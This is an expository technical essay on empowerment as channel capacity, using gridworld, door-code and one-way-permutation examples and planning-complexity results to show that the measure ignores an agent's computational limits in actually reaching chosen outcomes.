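# Channel capacity, computational limits and the outcomes an agent can actually reach

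## Channel capacity as a measure of what an agent can bring about

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's choice of actions can affect what happens to it later. An agent here is anything that senses and acts, such as an animal, a robot or a program. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the idea in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They wanted a score that would rank situations before anyone had set a task, and they noticed that people with more money, higher social rank or more available moves in Othello can do more. To measure this, they used channel capacity from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, treating the agent's actions as the message sent and whatever it senses afterwards as the message received.

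Roboticists and machine-learning researchers have mostly used empowerment as a drive for agents that have no external reward, but it is now also a candidate measure of power. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) examines it as one of two measures for detecting AI systems that gather power and people who lose it. An important limitation for that use is that capacity is a maximum over everything the agent could do, and the formula has no term for the work of finding out which actions lead where. An agent with little computing power can therefore score highly for outcomes it would never manage to find.

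### A world of nine cells

In this example, an agent moves around a three-by-three grid, and the cell it occupies is the state of the world. At each time step, the agent picks one of five actions: up, down, left, right or stay. If it moves into the outer wall, it stays where it was. The transition probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that the next state is $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Every transition probability here is 0 or 1, so the world is deterministic.

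A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. "Head for the centre and stay there" is a policy. An action sequence, such as "right, right", is more rigid because the actions for a fixed number of steps are all chosen in advance. With five actions, there are $5^n$ sequences of length $n$, so there are 25 of length two and 3,125 of length five.

### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

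Three quantities from Shannon's theory build on one another. Entropy measures uncertainty about a random variable $X$ before anyone observes it:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a two-headed coin has none. With $N$ possible outcomes the entropy is at most $\log_2 N$, and it gets there only when all $N$ are equally likely. Conditional entropy, $H(Y \mid X)$, is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains on average once $X$ is known. Mutual information is the difference between the two, that is, how much learning $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$:

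$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

A channel is a table $p(y \mid x)$ of how likely each output is for each input. The table alone does not fix a mutual information, because that also depends on how often the sender uses each input. Capacity removes the dependence by taking the best case:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

Klyubin and colleagues contrast capacity with mutual information, which is symmetric in $X$ and $Y$ and so cannot be used to distinguish influence from correlation. Capacity is the maximum of mutual information over input distributions. It presupposes a sender with complete control over the input, which makes it a causal quantity, and it depends only on the channel. This dependence on the channel alone is convenient for a measure meant to describe an agent's situation, but it also means that the agent's own habits don't affect the result.

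### Empowerment and the count of reachable states

Now let the input be a sequence of $n$ actions and the output the state $n$ steps later. The empowerment of a starting state $s$ is the capacity of that channel:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, S_n \mid s).$$

The maximum is taken over all probability distributions on action sequences. The 2005 definition uses the agent's sensor reading instead of the state $S_n$, and the two definitions are equivalent when the sensor shows the whole state.

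In a deterministic world, empowerment is $\log_2$ of the number of reachable states, meaning states that at least one available action sequence leads to. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) sets out the argument. Once the action sequence is known, the final state is certain, so $H(S_n \mid A_1,\dots,A_n) = 0$ and the mutual information is just $H(S_n)$. This entropy is largest when all reachable states are equally likely, which the agent can achieve by picking one sequence for each reachable state and choosing among those sequences with equal probability.

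For the centre and a corner of the nine-cell grid the numbers are:

| Start | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits |
| Corner | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits |

The centre cell has higher empowerment over short horizons. With four steps, the agent can reach the whole grid from either cell and their empowerment is equal, so any ranking of states by empowerment must specify $n$.

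The distribution over actions matters even without noise. Suppose the agent in the corner takes one step, choosing each of its five actions with equal probability. Two of the moves run into walls, so it stays put three times in five. The mutual information is then 1.37 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for a better mixture of actions.

Klyubin and colleagues ran the same count on an infinite grid, where an agent can reach $2n^2+2n+1$ cells in $n$ steps. For five steps, that is 61 cells, or 5.93 bits. Adding a box that cannot move blocks some paths and lowers empowerment near it to as little as 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box and the sensor reports both their positions, every distinguishable combination counts, and empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits. If the sensor leaves out the pushable box, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, as on the empty grid. Empowerment therefore measures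 what an agent can both change and later perceive, and the formula needs no special term for boxes.

### What noise does to the count

Shrink the world to two cells and two actions, "go left" and "go right", and add a wind that spoils one move in four, so that the agent lands in the other cell. Let the agent choose each action half the time. It is then equally likely to end up in either cell, so $H(S) = 1$. Once the action is known, what remains is the uncertainty of a three-to-one split:

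$$H(S \mid A) = \tfrac{3}{4}\log_2\tfrac{4}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4}\log_2 4 \approx 0.81.$$

The mutual information is about 0.19 bits. Any other mixture gives less, because it lowers $H(S)$ below 1 while $H(S \mid A)$ stays at 0.81. For instance, an agent that goes left nine times in ten ends up in the left cell with probability 0.7, and the mutual information is 0.07 bits. The capacity is therefore 0.19 bits, which Capdepuy (2010) also gives for this channel in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*.

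The agent can still reach both cells, so counting reachable cells would give one full bit, but the wind reduces the agent's empowerment by more than four fifths of that. If the wind grew until every move was equally likely to end in either cell, the agent would have no empowerment, just like an agent whose every action leads to the same place.

The hand calculation was easy because the wind affected both actions equally. If "go left" always works and "go right" works only half the time, the best mixture chooses "go right" two times in five, giving a capacity of 0.32 bits. With thousands of action sequences, the best mixture is too hard to guess, and the standard way to find it is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. The algorithm starts by giving every sequence some probability, then calculates how much each sequence's outcomes differ from the average outcome. It shifts probability towards the sequences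 whose outcomes differ most, and repeats until the estimate of the capacity stops changing.

### Fixed sequences and policies that react

So far we have assumed open-loop control, in which the agent chooses its whole action sequence at the start and carries it out without observing the results. Real agents observe the results as they go and can adjust their actions. How much this matters depends on the world. In a deterministic world, it doesn't increase the number of final states the agent can reach, because the agent can already predict every intermediate state from its own actions.

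With noise, an agent's empowerment can depend on whether it observes its state before acting. Suppose a gust first drops the agent into the left or right cell with equal probability, and the agent then has one action, "stay" or "switch". If it commits to either action without looking, it is equally likely to end in either cell, so its open-loop empowerment is zero. An agent that looks first can choose its final cell, which gives it one bit of empowerment.

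Feedback complicates the mathematics too, because influence now runs both ways. Imagine a coin that lands afresh at every step and an agent whose next action copies the last toss. Actions and tosses share plenty of mutual information, yet the agent has no effect on the coin. James Massey's directed information, from 1990, strips out the backward flow. In the form that Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, give, it is

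$$I(A_{1:n} \to S_{1:n}) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} I(A_{1:t};\, S_t \mid S_{1:t-1}).$$

Each term measures how much the actions up to time $t$ improve the prediction of the state at time $t$ once all the earlier states are known. For the coin-copying agent, every term is zero. Directed information never exceeds mutual information, and the two are equal when the agent acts without feedback. Capdepuy used directed information to define a closed-loop empowerment, maximizing it over policies that can react to what has happened so far.

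Salge and colleagues guessed in 2013 that in most scenarios this would make only a small difference in practice, and that the difference would take a lot of computation to calculate. Two of them later helped to build a case where it is large. *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) describes a gridworld where a narrow bridge, three steps long, connects a cramped region on the left to a large open one on the right. The bridge has water on both sides, and wind sometimes pushes the agent into a random neighbouring cell. An agent in the water can do nothing more, so its empowerment there is zero.

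Open-loop empowerment dips towards the middle of the bridge because so many action sequences fixed in advance end in the water, and an agent that always moves towards higher values stays on the left bank. When the calculation uses policies that can correct for the wind, the values rise steadily across the bridge. Without wind the two versions are equal, and the gap between them widens as the wind gets stronger. The bridge was designed to expose this difference, so it shows that open-loop values can badly understate control but gives less evidence of how often they do.

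Process empowerment, as they call it, is the largest mutual information between the final state and the whole preceding history of actions *and* observations. As they point out, it therefore includes some of the wind's influence. If a gust throws the agent into one of two cells and pins it there, the earlier observation predicts the final state perfectly, and the formula gives one bit for an agent that controls nothing. A purer version would count only the effect of the actions while still letting them depend on what the agent sees, but there is no ready algorithm of the Blahut–Arimoto type for computing it.

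Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use directed information, but measure it from the actions to the whole trajectory, meaning every state along the way. Their version is always at least as large as the open-loop one, because the policies it maximises over include fixed sequences and the trajectory includes the final state. In a deterministic world it equals $\log_2$ of the number of distinguishable trajectories, a different count from the one in the table. From the corner of the nine-cell grid there are 11 two-step trajectories but only 6 final cells, so the value is 3.46 bits instead of 2.58. "Empowerment with feedback" therefore refers to more than one quantity, and figures from different papers are comparable only if they measure the same one.

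### Potential and effective empowerment

All of these versions take the maximum over the ways an agent could choose its actions, so an agent in the centre of the grid has 2.32 bits of one-step empowerment whether or not it ever moves. The mutual information between its action and its next cell depends on how it actually chooses. This is zero if the agent always goes left and one bit if it chooses between left and right with equal probability. It reaches the capacity only if the agent uses all five actions equally often.

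In his thesis, Capdepuy distinguishes empowerment, the most information the agent could send through the channel with any controller, from the information flow that its actual controller produces. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, credit him with the distinction and remark that later work does not always keep to it. They use "potential empowerment" for the maximum and "effective empowerment" for what a particular way of behaving achieves.

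In their formal version a label $Z$ selects one of the agent's skills, where a skill is a policy that the agent follows from the starting state $s_0$. Future states $S_+$ come from a random stopping time instead of a fixed step $n$. For a given set of skills $\pi$,

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi, s_0) = I^{\pi}(Z;\, S_+ \mid s_0), \qquad \mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi, s_0).$$

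The agent draws the label uniformly. This loses no generality, because a skill that should be used more often can have more labels. Effective empowerment is high when someone who saw only where the agent ended up could tell which skill it had used. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) distinguishes effective empowerment, which evaluates a set of policies from a given state, from potential empowerment, which evaluates the state itself.

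Ji and colleagues illustrate potential and effective empowerment with a hiker on a mountain. Climbing to the summit and staying there raises her potential empowerment, since every trail starts at the top. Effective empowerment measures how much she varies her trail down from day to day, so it can be zero even when potential empowerment is high. A low effective value doesn't establish that she lacks options, because a hiker who takes the same trail every day produces zero bits whether she knows no other way down or happens to like that one.

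Empowerment was intended from the start to measure an agent's potential rather than actual influence. In 2005 Klyubin and colleagues described it as how much the agent could do "in principle", which they said generally differs from the change it actually makes. In *Empowerment*, a companion paper from the same year, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv ask the reader to imagine an agent with "free will" that can perform any sequence of actions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues state that the maximising behaviour is used to score a state and does not model what any agent will do. The capacity is a maximum over all distributions over action sequences. An agent's actual behaviour is one of these distributions, so it can never generate more information than the capacity. Some of the other distributions include sequences that the agent has no practical way of working out.

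## What the capacity formula takes for granted

To compute the empowerment of a state, someone has to write down the state, work out where each action sequence leads, and find the best way of mixing the sequences. Klyubin and colleagues wanted to describe an agent's body and surroundings, and ignoring the work these steps take does no harm for that purpose. Ignoring it becomes a problem when someone reads the result as the agent's power, because a real agent has to do the same work with its own senses and computing time, and it may fail.

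### The steps of the maximisation

Write $a$ for a whole action sequence, so that empowerment is the maximum of $I(A;\, S_n \mid s)$ over $p(a)$. The $s$ after the bar is the complete state of the world at the start, including any parts of it that the agent cannot see. An agent often knows only a context $k$, such as "somewhere in the north of the maze". Salge and colleagues handle this by averaging the dynamics over the states $r$ that fit the context,

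$$p(s' \mid a, k) = \sum_r p(s' \mid a, r)\,p(r \mid k),$$

and taking the capacity of the averaged channel. On average over contexts, the result is never higher than the value for an agent that knows its exact state, and never lower than the value for one that knows nothing about it. The agent in the gust of wind, which had one bit of empowerment if it looked before acting and none if it didn't, is an example.

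The formula also needs the dynamics, a table of where every action sequence leads. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) computed empowerment for an agent in a Minecraft-like world. It counted only the outcomes that the agent's sensors could tell apart, but it calculated them with a complete model of the world, and it notes that the agent's own perspective does not limit the calculation. An agent that has to learn the dynamics can only estimate its empowerment, and the estimate will be poor if its model is.

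The formula also takes a maximum over the ways the agent could distribute its choices among actions. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) shows how much this can matter with an agent that has 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect and one a different effect. If the agent chooses uniformly, the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits, because the unusual action comes up once in a hundred times. The best distribution gives that action half of the probability, and the capacity is one bit. The paper uses this to argue for capacity, since uniform choice understates the effect of having a real option. But the capacity would still be one bit with any number of useless actions, however hard it was to pick out the useful one.

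With 100 actions, the agent could try them all, but there are far more sequences of actions. In the game world, an agent with 12 actions per step has about $1.5 \times 10^{16}$ sequences of 15 steps. Earlier work on that world tried a random sample of them and sometimes missed large regions that an agent could enter only by a very specific opening, such as crossing a bridge. The 2018 method searches a tree of actions and spends more of its effort on openings that have already led to new states. If the search stops too early, it underestimates empowerment. That error depends on how much computing power the person measuring empowerment has, but empowerment itself still includes every sequence, whether or not the agent could find it.

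The capacity formula also assumes that the channel is used many times. Capacity is the rate at which a sender can transmit reliably over many uses with a good code, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that this also holds for empowerment. In the two-cell world where wind spoils one move in four, the capacity is 0.19 bits per move. Over a thousand moves, an agent could transmit close to 190 bits with very few errors, provided that it and the receiver had agreed on a code. An agent that moves only once can't benefit from such a code, and has a three in four chance of ending up in the cell it wanted.

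Shannon's proof that good codes exist also leaves out the computation needed to use them. The codewords in the proof are random, and the receiver has to compare what arrives with every codeword, which takes about $2^{190}$ comparisons for 190 bits. Engineers have since found codes that need little computation for simple noise of this kind, but the capacity doesn't depend on whether such codes are known.

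In a deterministic world there is no noise to correct, so one use of the channel is enough. The code is a list with one action sequence for each reachable state. To reach a particular state, an agent needs to look it up in this list, but the capacity formula requires only that the list exists.

### Different outcomes and chosen outcomes

Suppose a jukebox has 100 unlabelled buttons, each of which plays a different song. A newcomer can press any button, so there are 100 reachable outcomes and the capacity is $\log_2 100$, or 6.64 bits. A regular customer who has memorised the buttons has the same capacity. If somebody asks for a particular song, the regular can play it every time, while the newcomer succeeds one time in a hundred.

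The newcomer can produce many different outcomes, and the regular can also produce a chosen one. The second ability is what attainment probability measures: the probability that a given agent brings about a given goal when it is trying to. Suppose the newcomer has time to try $k$ different buttons before the request comes. The chance that the requested song is among them is $k/100$. If it isn't, one of the remaining $100-k$ buttons is the right one and a guess succeeds with probability $1/(100-k)$. Adding the two cases gives

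$$\frac{k}{100} + \frac{100-k}{100}\cdot\frac{1}{100-k} = \frac{k+1}{100}.$$

After trying 30 buttons, the newcomer can satisfy 31 requests in a hundred. The practice leaves the jukebox's capacity unchanged at 6.64 bits.

Swapping which outcome follows which choice leaves mutual information unchanged, so it cannot detect this kind of difference. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this for a person who uses an interface to pursue one of several goals. In their smallest example there are two goals, and the interface delivers the intended one nine times out of ten and otherwise fails in the same way for both. The mutual information between the person's goal and what happens, which they call goal revelation, is 0.9 bits. They then swap the outcomes, so that pursuing either goal produces what the other would have produced. The person now never gets what they want, but someone who watches the results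 learns just as much about the person's goal, so the mutual information is still 0.9 bits. The same holds with more goals, as long as each goal is given a different goal's outcome and pursuing one goal never originally achieved another by accident.

A person with two goals would soon notice the swap and ask for the opposite of what they wanted. They would again succeed nine times in ten, and the interface would be nearly as useful as before. This remedy depends on how hard it is to work out which request leads to which outcome, and that can range from trivial to practically impossible.

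### A door with a secret code

An agent can fail to find the right action because it lacks a fact or because it cannot work out what follows from the facts it has. A door with a six-digit code can illustrate both failures.

The agent gets one guess, and the door then either opens or stays shut. Suppose first that the analyst treats the code as part of the known state. Only one of the million guesses opens the door, so there are two reachable outcomes and the capacity is one bit. The agent achieves this capacity by typing the correct code half of the time, so writing down its distribution over guesses requires writing down the code. An agent that types at random produces only about 0.00002 bits.

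Now suppose that the agent doesn't know the code and the analyst averages over the possible codes. Every guess then has a one in a million chance of opening the door. Since all the actions have the same effect, the capacity is zero. This is reasonable, because the agent may guess correctly but its choice of guess doesn't change its chance of success. If the agent could also walk away without guessing, it could choose between a chance of zero and a chance of one in a million, and its capacity would be about half a millionth of a bit.

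Partial knowledge gives values in between:

| What the agent knows | Capacity after averaging | Chance of opening the door |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the code | 0 bits | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| The first five digits | 0.05 bits | 1 in 10 |
| That the code is one of two numbers | 0.32 bits | 1 in 2 |
| The whole code | 1 bit | 1 |

Capacity also depends on the number of guesses allowed. If the door accepts a million attempts and stays open once it has opened, an agent that knows nothing about the code can try every code and be sure to get in, or it can repeat one guess and almost certainly stay out. Its averaged capacity is then very nearly one bit.

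Capacity can therefore account for missing information if the analyst leaves the code out of the known state and averages over the possibilities the agent cannot rule out. The resulting capacity rises as the agent learns more.

### A door whose code follows from public data

Suppose the manufacturer prints a 617-digit number next to the keypad. The number is the product of two large primes, and the code is six digits from the middle of the smaller prime. The agent can read the number and knows the rule, so it has all the facts it needs.

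To get the code, the agent would have to factor the printed number, and nobody knows how to factor numbers of this size on existing computers. As far as anyone knows, an agent that cannot factor it can do little better than guess, so it still opens the door about once in a million times. But only one code is compatible with the printed number. An analyst who averages over the codes consistent with the agent's information therefore has only one to include, and the capacity goes back to one bit.

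The error is to assume that an agent already knows every consequence of what it knows, which philosophers call logical omniscience. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) traces the problem to Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 work on the logic of knowledge. Halpern and Pucella explain in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* that the problem arises because, in the standard logic, an agent knows whatever is true in every world it considers possible. A number has the same factors in every possible world, so anyone who knows the number counts as knowing its factors. One of their examples is an attacker who cannot factor a large number and is therefore not logically omniscient.

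Ordinary probability theory makes the same assumption when it gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1. Given the printed number, the correct code has probability 1 and the other 999,999 have probability 0.

Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) uses an example that shows why this is a strange account of knowledge. The largest known prime at the time was $2^{43112609}-1$. The phrase "the first prime larger than $2^{43112609}-1$" also picks out exactly one prime, and it is easy to write a program that is certain to find it eventually, yet nobody would say that this larger prime was known. Aaronson's explanation is that we have a fast method for getting the digits of $2^k-1$ from $k$, but nobody has a comparably fast method that provably finds the next prime. Similarly, the printed number completely determines the door code, but the agent still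 doesn't have the code.

A natural repair is to insist on the uniform distribution anyway and say that the agent, for all it can tell, might face any of the million codes. The capacity is then zero again. But this means giving a positive probability to 999,999 mathematical falsehoods, and something has to determine which falsehoods are still open to an agent and which ones it has ruled out. Halpern and Pucella compare four ways of describing agents like this:

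- list the statements that the agent knows;
- require the agent to be aware of a statement before it can know it;
- give the agent an algorithm, and say that it knows whatever the algorithm answers "yes" to;
- let the agent consider impossible worlds, in which, for example, the printed number has different factors.

The last of these would allow an average over a million codes. The third describes the agent's situation more directly, since its algorithm would have to return "don't know" for every code. Without further conditions, all four approaches can represent the same states of knowledge. Halpern and Pucella show that this no longer holds if the agent must consider at least one world possible, and add that the difference matters particularly when probabilities are involved. Averaging over codes requires probabilities, so the choice of approach affects the answer here. With any of them,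 the analyst has to describe how the agent reasons, which the capacity formula does not include.

An informant who tells the agent the code to either door enables it to get in, but this changes the agent's capacity only at the first door. There, the code supplies about 20 bits of information, and the agent's averaged capacity rises from zero to one bit. At the second door, the capacity was already one bit before the agent learned the code, and it stays the same.

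A few researchers have criticised empowerment on these grounds. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that it ignores bounded rationality and whether people can attain their goals, and they build a measure from the probabilities of attaining goals instead. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) measures how many goals a person can freely choose to reach, and treats limited information and limited cognitive ability as separate constraints.

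### Typing into a one-way permutation

The second door has a capacity of only one bit, but in the next example the gap can be made arbitrarily large. Neither the example nor its derivations come from a published source, but each step uses only the definitions and simple facts about random permutations.

A machine accepts a string $a$ of 128 bits, computes $f(a)$, and puts the world into the state $f(a)$. The function $f$ is a permutation, so every 128-bit string is the output for exactly one input. Before typing anything, the agent can run its own copy of the routine for $f$ $2^{40}$ times (about a trillion), which would take 18 minutes at a billion runs per second. It can then type only one string.

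The agent has no way to run the machine backwards. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, so the example uses an idealised version, a function $f$ drawn at random from all the permutations of 128-bit strings and then left fixed. The function has no pattern to exploit, and the agent can learn about it only by running it.

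**Capacity.** There are $2^{128}$ strings to type and each leads to a different state. The world is deterministic, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \log_2 2^{128} = 128 \text{ bits}.$$

The one-line calculation counts the reachable states without determining which string leads to which state. It does not include the $2^{40}$ runs.

**Attainment probability.** Now somebody picks a target state $t$ at random and asks the agent to produce it. This is the jukebox again with more buttons. After $q$ different trial runs the agent has found the right string with probability $q/2^{128}$. Otherwise, every untried string is equally likely to be the right one, and it has to guess. The probability of success is

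$$\frac{q+1}{2^{128}}, \qquad \text{which for } q = 2^{40} \text{ is about } 2^{-88}, \text{ or } 3 \times 10^{-27}.$$

Choosing the trial strings more cleverly cannot improve on this, because failed trials give no hint about where the target is. For each of the $2^{128}$ states, some available action leads there with certainty, but the agent will practically never find it.

**More computation.** If the agent can run $f$ twice as often, its probability of success doubles to about $2^{-87}$. To reach the target half of the time, it would need $2^{127}$ runs, which would take about $5 \times 10^{21}$ years at a billion runs per second. With a quantum computer, the probability of success after $\kappa$ runs can grow like $\kappa^2$ divided by the number of strings. *Tight Bounds for Inverting Permutations via Compressed Oracle Arguments* (2021) proves that this rate is the best possible up to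 a constant factor. For $2^{40}$ runs, it gives a probability of roughly $2^{-48}$, which is still tiny but about a trillion times higher than without a quantum computer. If the agent had a fast method of inverting $f$, it could find the right string for any target and succeed every time.

The capacity is 128 bits in all of these cases. It is also 128 bits for a second machine that simply puts the world into whatever state the agent types:

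| Machine and agent | Capacity | Chance of producing a chosen state |
|---|---|---|
| Machine that copies the typed string | 128 bits | 1 |
| Machine that applies $f$, $2^{40}$ runs beforehand | 128 bits | about $2^{-88}$ |
| The same, $2^{41}$ runs | 128 bits | about $2^{-87}$ |
| The same, $2^{40}$ runs on a quantum computer | 128 bits | roughly $2^{-48}$ |
| The same, with a fast method of inverting $f$ | 128 bits | 1 |

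An agent that always moves towards higher empowerment would be indifferent between the two machines, but it would prefer the one that applies a permutation if that machine had a 129-bit keyboard.

### Measuring what the agent actually does

Measuring effective empowerment, the information that the agent's own behaviour produces, does not fix the problem in this example. The agent can reach its full capacity without any thought by skipping the trial runs and typing a uniformly random string. All $2^{128}$ final states are then equally likely and the typed string determines which one occurs, so the mutual information is 128 bits.

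The same holds in the formal version that Ji and colleagues use, where each string can be a skill and drawing the label uniformly gives 128 bits. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes using the mutual information between an agent's actions and the next state as a training reward, to push a policy towards the capacity. On this machine, an agent that types at random would already earn the largest possible reward, so the reward would not train it to get better at reaching chosen states.

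Realised information can also differ between agents that are equally good at the task. Suppose two agents face the same random target and make the same $2^{40}$ trial runs. An agent that finds the right string types it. If the search fails, the first agent always types the same untried string, while the second picks an untried string at random. Both have the same chance of success, about $2^{-88}$. The first agent types the same string nearly every time, so the mutual information between its action and the final state is practically zero, compared with 128 bits for the second agent.

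Effective empowerment, Ji and colleagues' measure, is supposed to be large when someone who sees the outcome could tell which skill the agent used. An observer of this machine sees $f(a)$ and would have to invert $f$ to find $a$. Effective empowerment can still be high because mutual information ignores the computation needed for that inversion. *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (2026) proves the closest published parallel to this example. One observer sees a random string $X$ of $n$ bits and another sees only $f(X)$, where $f$ is a one-way permutation. Each observation carries $n$ bits of information about $X$. Both observers must then say whether the number of ones in a randomly chosen part of $X$ is odd or even. The first can quickly count them, but the second, if limited to efficient methods, cannot do noticeably better than tossing a coin. The proof assumes that $f$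 really is one-way and concerns what happens as $n$ grows, so it gives no figure for 128 bits.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) traces several puzzles in information theory to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computation. For example, in Shannon's theory a deterministic calculation can never create information. But a good pseudorandom generator turns a short seed into a long string that looks random to anyone with limited computing time, and for them the string contains much more information than the seed did.

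### What the agent can control, and whether averaging can find it

The attainment probability of $2^{-88}$ applies when the agent needs one exact final state, but the agent can reliably reach less specific goals. Suppose it only needs the final state to begin with 36 zeros. One state in $2^{36}$ qualifies, so $2^{40}$ trial runs yield 16 suitable strings on average, and the chance of finding none is about one in nine million. The same holds for any other pattern in the first 36 bits. For a 50-bit pattern, the agent's chance of success drops to about one in a thousand. The agent therefore has reliable control over slightly fewer than 40 of the 128 bits.

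There is a way to get a similar figure from the capacity formula, and it gives a defender of capacity the best available reply. Treat $f$ as something that the agent doesn't know, as with the secret door code, and average over all the permutations that agree with its trial runs. Each of the $q$ strings that it has tried leads to a known state. All the untried strings now have the same effect, because each leads to a random one of the remaining states. The agent therefore has $q+1$ distinguishable options, and the capacity of the averaged channel is

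$$\log_2(q+1) \approx 40 \text{ bits}.$$

Capacity is zero before the first run and rises by about one bit each time the number of runs doubles. The probability of attaining a random target is exactly $(2^{40}+1)/2^{128}$, the number of options divided by the number of states. According to this reply, capacity is a sound measure, and the analyst misapplied it by treating $f$ as part of the known dynamics when the agent had yet to learn it.

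The reply works for a random permutation because the agent's computations can be treated as observations. Each run reveals one entry of a table, and all the agent learns about the other entries is that none of them leads to the same state. But a real function has a program that the agent can read. Once the agent has read it, only one function fits what it knows, so the average covers a single case and the capacity is 128 bits again. To keep the figure of 40 bits, the analyst has to pretend that the agent hasn't read the program.

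This pretence may do little harm for a function that nobody knows how to attack. But most problems, such as a maze, a chess position or a combination lock with worn keys, have structure that lets an agent rule out many possibilities in an hour of thought without trying them one by one. To average over what remains, the analyst would need to know which possibilities the agent had ruled out by then and how likely it should find the others. Both depend on the agent's algorithm as well as on the world.

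## What complexity theory says about finding a plan

The most direct way to find a plan is to try every action sequence, but with $|A|$ actions available at each step, there are $|A|^n$ sequences of length $n$, which soon becomes too many to test. The grid's five actions give about $9 \times 10^{20}$ sequences of 30 steps, and a computer testing a billion per second would take almost 30,000 years to try them all.

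However, the search can be easy even when there are many possible sequences. An agent in the nine-cell grid that wants to be in a particular cell after 30 steps can work outwards from its current cell, noting the first route it finds to each new cell. This takes at most 45 lookups, one for each combination of cell and action, and the agent can fill the remaining steps with "stay". Showing that a plan is infeasible to compute requires ruling out every such shortcut, including those nobody has thought of yet. *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 2011) therefore distinguishes the complexity of an algorithm from the complexity of a problem, which covers all imaginable algorithms.

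Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems, such as "is there a plan that reaches this goal?", by how the work grows with the length of the input. Three classes matter here:

- P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length.
- NP contains the problems where an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it could have found one.
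- PSPACE contains the problems that some algorithm solves with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it. Complete problems are therefore the hardest in their class. P is contained in NP, and NP is contained in PSPACE. Most researchers expect all three to differ, but nobody has proved even that P differs from PSPACE.

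### Worlds with every state written out

A Markov decision process is a world like the grid, with a probability for each transition and a reward or cost at each step. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, studied how hard it is to compute the best policy for one. If the agent always sees the current state, the problem is P-complete, which means that an ordinary computer can solve it in polynomial time, but spreading the work over many processors most likely won't speed it up dramatically. This holds whether the process runs for a fixed number of steps, runs forever with later costs discounted, or runs forever and is judged by its average cost. In deterministic worlds, parallel computers can solve all three versions very fast.

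The planning problem is PSPACE-complete if the agent sees only part of the state, and NP-complete if it sees nothing and has to commit to its actions in advance. The original definition of empowerment uses such fixed sequences of actions, so in a noisy world it can count sequences that are hard to find even when the agent has a full list of the states.

A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a logical formula made of clauses such as "$x$ or not $y$ or $z$", all of which must be true. One clause is picked at random, and the agent then sets the variables to true or false, one per step. It reaches the goal if its settings make the picked clause true. With 200 clauses and 50 variables, this world has only about 20,000 states, because each state records just the clause, the next variable and whether the clause is already true. An agent that sees the clause can easily make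 it true, but one that doesn't can be sure of reaching the goal only if its settings make all 200 clauses true. Finding such settings is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also considered an agent that gets help beforehand. The preparation can take any amount of time, but once the agent starts acting it has only polynomial time and memory. They showed that with partial observation, even this agent most likely cannot follow an optimal policy. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* recounts a 1999 proof by Madani and colleagues that, if the process may run forever, no algorithm can decide in general whether a good enough policy exists.

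Considering only policies with short descriptions makes the problem a little easier in theory, but it is still at least as hard as any problem in NP. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best small policy under partial observation is complete for $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$, a class that lies between NP and PSPACE.

### Worlds with a short description

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis measured running time relative to the length of a list of all the states, but few interesting worlds come with such a list. A panel of 100 switches has $2^{100}$ states, about $10^{30}$, yet a few lines of text describe it completely. An algorithm that looks at each state once runs in time linear in the number of states, but here it would take too long to finish. For some very compact kinds of description, *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (2000) reports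 that no algorithm can compute the optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the description. This result is proven without assuming that P and NP are different.

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) studies a deterministic version. STRIPS is an early language for describing planning problems. A state is a list of facts, each true or false. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold for it to work, and effects, which are facts it makes true or false. Even when the agent knows the starting state and all the rules, deciding whether any plan leads from the start to the goal is PSPACE-complete.

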